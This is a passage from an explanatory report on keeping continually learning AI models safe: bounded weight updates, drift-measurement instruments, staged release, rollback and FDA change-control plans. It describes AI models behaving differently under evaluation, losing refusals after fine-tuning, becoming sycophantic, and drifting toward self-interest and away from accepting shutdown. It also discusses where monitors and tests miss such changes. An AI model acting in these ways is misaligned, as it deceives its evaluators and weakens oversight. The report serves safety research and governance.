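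In-cell learning stores new knowledge in the position of each weight within its range. Training might move the 0.3 to 0.33, which still rounds to 0.3. The weight that the model uses is

w = ŵ + M tanh(t),

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance to the nearer end of the range, less a small margin, and t is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w cannot leave its range whatever training does to t. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

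Because this limit is part of the formula, no projection is necessary. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) describes a network layer with a similar advantage. Every weight setting its design allows preserves a mathematical property called monotonicity, so training cannot break it. This approach works for properties that a designer can build into a formula, but nobody has managed to do that for refusing dangerous requests.

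Liu and colleagues say that the tests of the released model do not carry over to the updated one. In one run, training went badly wrong, and the researchers moved every weight back to the nearest point in its range. Rounding would still have recovered the original file, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2 million, compared with between 11 and 29 for the released model.

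The method did retain new facts well. Liu and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights six sets of 500 facts, with rehearsal of the earlier sets. After every second set they rounded the weights again to create a new 4-bit file, which restored room for learning. They ran the whole sequence twice:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of its initial learning that any earlier set kept | 94.0% | 92.8% |
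| Facts recalled just after learning the first set | 76.1% | 81.8% |
| Facts recalled just after learning the sixth set | 37.6% | 44.7% |

The model kept most of what it learned but became much worse at learning more, an example of loss of plasticity. Its general abilities also declined. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text, fell by 13.7 points over a full sequence, and its scores on three other tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

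Creating a new 4-bit file lowered average test scores by 0.80 ± 0.24 points over five such events. In the 8-billion-weight model, each new file changed about a third of the stored values. The guarantee of exact recovery then applies to the new file, so a developer who wants the original has to keep a copy of it.

Computer arithmetic can also break a guarantee that is mathematically correct. In two sequences with a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its range at the sixth update. The first attempt with the larger model failed on thousands of weights because the model's storage format could not represent very small values precisely enough. The researchers now freeze such weights and check every weight after each update.

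### What a certificate leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the stated requirement, on the kind of input that the researchers sampled. In the two-weight example, the certificate guarantees positive scores on (2, 1) and (1, −0.5) for any weights between 0.7 and 1.3. It does not cover (1, −0.9), where the update from the original weights to the clamped weights, (0.7, 1.3), changes a correct score of 0.1 to an incorrect −0.47.

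For a large model, the sampled distribution can be very specific. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. Its certificate applies to outputs from a particular model with a particular system prompt, set of sampling settings and distribution of user prompts. If any of these changes, so does the distribution, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

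Rare inputs can be a problem even when the sample includes them, because the requirement usually applies to an average score. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a chatbot could stop refusing dangerous requests entirely and its average score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer who wants to certify that an update preserves refusals therefore needs a separate sample of dangerous requests.

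That sample has to be large if the acceptable failure rate is low. If the model passes on all N requests, the developer can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below about 4.6/N. To show with that confidence that the model fails on fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000, the developer would need about 46,000 independently drawn dangerous requests with no failures. But attackers choose their own prompts, and they can look for the kinds of request the sample missed.

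A developer could use a detector to flag inputs outside the certified distribution, but detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs, and the certificate does not improve the detector's accuracy.

A certificate can also protect outdated answers. If the old task includes naming a country's prime minister, and an election changes who that is, the correct name counts as an error under the certificate. The developer then has to correct the old examples and compute a new box, but it may not be possible to compute one around the current weights because they still produce the old name.

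## How are changing models tested, reversed and regulated?

Nobody can yet prove that an update to a whole chatbot is safe, so its developer has to test the updated model. A model that learns from its users may change again before the test results are ready. A regulator who approved one version has to decide which later versions the approval covers.

### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months.

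Some of those users are security researchers, and CodeBot learns more about attacking computer systems from legitimate discussions with them. Others object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a good reason for asking. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot could learn to give in to objections. It might also become more cautious with formal, systematic questions like the ones evaluators ask, which would make it look safer in a new test than it is in use. These changes could all happen without anyone attacking the model.

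CodeBot is hypothetical, but Qi and colleagues' experiments make the weakening of refusals plausible, since ordinary fine-tuning data was enough to cause it.

Repeating the evaluation can distort its results. If the model learns from its conversations with evaluators, it may learn to pass their tests without becoming safer. The developer can keep those conversations out of the training data, but discarding every version that fails and training until one passes still selects versions for their test scores.

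### What retesting costs

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk updated in 2026, the researcher Stephanie Chan suggests that the seriousness of the problem depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute.

That would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day. If a short safety test takes 1,000 replies, testing every version would take 720 million replies a day. If the test wrongly flags 5% of unchanged versions as changed, it could raise up to 36,000 false alarms a day. In another of Chan's scenarios, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning, so there would be billions of different models.

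Small changes can add up, so testing only after large updates could miss a substantial change, though it would take less work. Suppose each update lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.5 percentage points, and the test can detect a fall of 3 points or more. Comparing each version with the one that evaluators originally tested would probably reveal the fall after about six updates, whereas comparing each version with the previous one would probably miss it even after 20 updates had lowered the rate by 10 points.

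The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that drifted further would need a new evaluation. Regulators would first have to choose a measure of distance and find out how precise it is.

### Measuring disposition drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures drift by asking a model how it would behave. One set of 30 questions tests self-interest, such as whether the model declines access or resources that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Each of these questions has six phrasings. The instrument also includes 35 requests that test whether the model refuses to help with harmful tasks.

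A separate language model classifies each reply as aligned or not. Drift is the difference between two versions in the percentage of aligned replies.

Kaplan first ran a null test, which checks how much results differ when nothing has changed. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered the questions twice. The two sets of self-interest replies typically differed by about 3 percentage points by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which matches the rate of about 5% expected by chance.

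Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, so a test with a standard error of 1.1 points can detect a drift of about 3 points. Detecting a drift half that size takes four times as many questions.

The experiments used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. With reasoning on, nearly all of Qwen's self-interest replies were aligned and varied little, so the test could detect a drift of about 3 points. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, the drift had to reach about 6.5 to 11 points to be detected. For harmful requests it had to reach 11 to 23 points, so that part of the test could miss a serious change.

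Many studies of emergent misalignment report much smaller differences. According to Kaplan, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Repeated answers to the same few questions are not independent, so more replies are needed in practice.

Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to see how the instrument responds to known amounts of harmful data. The table shows how many percentage points self-interest drifted compared with the same model trained only on correct answers.

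| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave a share of aligned replies that was 30 points lower. In a separate experiment with the same share of harmful answers, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

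The model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions, because its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so results from a test with reasoning on may not apply to the model people use.

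Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. In Qwen, these measurements changed steadily as the share of harmful training data rose, even when the answers it gave with reasoning did not. But training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking measurement about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's behaviour less aligned. So these measurements can be used to detect that a model has changed, but not to tell whether the change is harmful.

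An overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the combined score showed no clear change, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

The estimate of 3 points for the smallest detectable drift is somewhat optimistic, because results for the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers. To detect a drift that small, a developer would have to test both versions of the model on the same server.

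The measured change also depends on the reference model. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. The main comparison leaves out this loss because its reference model had the same training on correct advice. This helps isolate the effect of the harmful answers, but a developer deciding whether to release an update needs to know the total change. Kaplan therefore recommends testing the original model as well.

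### Checking a fixed set of prompts

Tests like Kaplan's can only detect changes in the tendencies their questions cover. An easier but less specific check is to measure how much a model's predictions have changed on a fixed set of prompts. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tried this on three models with about 1 billion weights each. They trained each model to classify central bank statements, then to answer science questions, then to do arithmetic, with 500 examples for each task.

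After each task, the researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from those of its original version. They used KL divergence, averaged over a reference set of prompts that they never used for training. These were the results after the first task:

| | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the first task (percentage points) | 32.7 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Average accuracy on all three tasks | 52.2% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
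| Divergence on the reference set | 3.02 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Gemma had improved the most on the new task, and its average accuracy was close to the other models'. But its predictions on the reference set had changed about six times as much as theirs. After training on the science questions, its accuracy on the bank statements fell from 55% to 31%. By the end, its average accuracy was 32%, compared with 59% for Qwen and 49% for Llama.

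The reference set gave an early warning about Gemma, but it may not do so reliably. Across the three models, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.85 with the tasks in this order but only −0.29 with the order reversed. Paula and colleagues say the measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to decide when to intervene.

The measure also covers only the first token after each prompt. Suppose a model used to begin its reply with "The" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time, and training reverses these probabilities. The divergence for that prompt is 1.76, even if both versions choose answer B. The researchers trained the models to reply with just a letter or a number, so some of the measured drift may come from the new format.

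### Tests that don't need the current answer

Chan suggests two other methods that might still work when models keep changing. One is an online classifier, a separate program that checks inputs or replies while the model is in use. The classifier can be a language model or a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Chan says probes do this about as well as language models and cost far less.

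A weight update can change the activity that a probe relies on, so the developer may have to retrain the probe afterward. A classifier that reads only the text avoids this problem but takes more compute. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, harmless fine-tuning left a model's internal signs of danger intact, so a probe might still catch a dangerous request that the model no longer refuses.

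Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats related inputs consistently. If the model gives output y for input x, it should also give y for f(x), where f is a change that should not affect the answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030.

Suppose a city bans right turns at red lights, and a developer updates a driving model to follow the new law. A tester shows the model 1,000 junctions by day and the same junctions at night, and records whether it would turn. Before the update, the model made the same decision in 990 pairs. Afterwards, it does so in only 850, perhaps because most of the new training examples were from daytime. The tester has found a fault without needing to know the current law.

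However, a model that ignored the ban both by day and at night would pass the test, so someone still has to check its decisions against the current law. The tester also has to choose changes that shouldn't affect the correct decision. At a junction where the ban applies only during the day, a model that correctly made different decisions by day and at night would fail the test.

A tester could use a similar method on a chatbot by asking a question normally, then asking it again and requesting the answer as a Python string. This could have revealed the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, but only if the tester had thought of that format. Chan says nobody has yet applied online classifiers or metamorphic tests to continual learning, and that these methods are unlikely to be enough.

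### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and an update causes serious harm in one conversation in 10,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 1,000 harmful conversations on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause about 10.

Someone has to notice those 10 conversations before the wider release. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but they seemed to like it. Frequent updates also leave less time for a trial. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, four newer versions would be ready before a one-day trial finished.

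Reversing an update, known as rollback, usually requires a copy of the earlier weights. Saving a 16-gigabyte copy of a model with 8 billion weights every five hours would take about 77 gigabytes a day. This much storage is manageable for one model but not for a million personal ones, although a developer who trains only small LoRA updates could store much less.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what each model learned during deployment. If the logs included the training data and settings for each update, a developer could restore the last good version and repeat the later updates without the harmful examples. But the developer would first have to find out when the problem began. If the first harmful update was on day 10 and someone discovers the problem on day 30, restoring the version from day 29 would not remove it.

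Restoring the weights does not undo what the faulty version did, such as the advice that GPT-4o had already given. An agent might have sent emails, deleted files or written code that other programs now depend on. If it also saved notes, the restored model may read and follow them. Training the next model on conversations with the faulty version could also bring the problem back, so the developer needs to check both the notes and the training data.

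### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses scans. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets them make such changes without a new application if the FDA has already authorised a "predetermined change control plan" that covers the changes.

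The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), says that a plan should have three parts. The December 2024 version of the guidance describes them in detail:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and how they will affect the device's performance.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the standards that each change must meet.
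- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company makes software that detects lung disease, and hospitals start buying a new make of scanner. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the software on scans from the new machine. The protocol might require the retrained software to detect at least 92% of cases on those scans, and its detection rate on scans from the old machine to fall by no more than 1 percentage point. If the software reached 94% on the new scans but dropped 3 points on the old ones, the company could not release it under the plan.

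The test scans would have to be separate from the training data, and should generally come from several other hospitals. The plan could not allow the software to start diagnosing heart disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The 2024 version also covers continuous learning, in which software makes the changes automatically. A plan has to state how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, such as once a year or continuously. It should also specify whether every device will receive the same update or adapt to particular hospitals or patients. The FDA suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change, but it does not say what those limits should be.

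The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If they don't, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new authorisation. The 2025 version also explains when a device modification still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

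Another rule helps prevent small changes from adding up. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. The manufacturer can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

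### Laws that assume a finished model

Some provisions of AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain new abilities from their users. For example, a model that knew little about dangerous biology at release might learn more while working in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

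Some experts would rather regulate AI companies' policies and practices than individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes might happen after a model has left the company's control.

It would also be harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it for some time. The model learns from this use and begins to discriminate illegally against clients.

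The agent caused the change but did not intend it, and may have had no way to detect it. The developer knows much more about the model but no longer controls what it learns. Saved versions could help investigators find out when the discrimination began, but courts or lawmakers would still have to decide who should pay for the harm.

Regulators could respond by monitoring each user's model continuously, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could threaten privacy. They could also restrict how developers allow their models to change, for example by approving a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does, or by requiring models to stay frozen between releases.

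### Pre-approved bounds or frozen models?

The main argument for approving changes in advance is that freezing a model does not keep it accurate. If a hospital replaces its scanners, software that once worked well may start to miss disease. Under an authorised plan, the manufacturer can correct this without waiting for a new approval. The plan also sets the standards before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer can't relax them for an update that performs badly. If the model is small enough, the plan could even include a mathematical proof that no permitted update will break a stated requirement.

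This approach works only if a company can describe the permitted changes and measure their effects. A company can do that for lung scans from a new machine, because doctors can establish the correct diagnoses. It is much harder for a chatbot that learns from whatever its users say. A limit on drift might not help either, because Kaplan's test measured almost no drift with reasoning on in a model that had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off.

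Freezing a model's weights ensures that people use the same weights that evaluators tested. Investigators can reproduce a harmful reply more easily, and the developer needs to keep only one copy of the weights for each release. A frozen model can still receive new facts through its context or external memory, though these can also change its behaviour.

A law that only required developers to freeze deployed models could be easy to satisfy without improving safety. Cursor's Composer would already comply, even with a new version every five hours. To improve safety, the law would also have to require a thorough evaluation before each release, which would make updates slower and more expensive.

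Pre-approved changes seem workable for medical software with a narrow purpose and reliable test data. For general-purpose chatbots, the case for frozen releases is currently stronger, because nobody can list every acceptable change in advance and the available tests can miss serious changes. However, users may then have to wait for corrections, including safety improvements.
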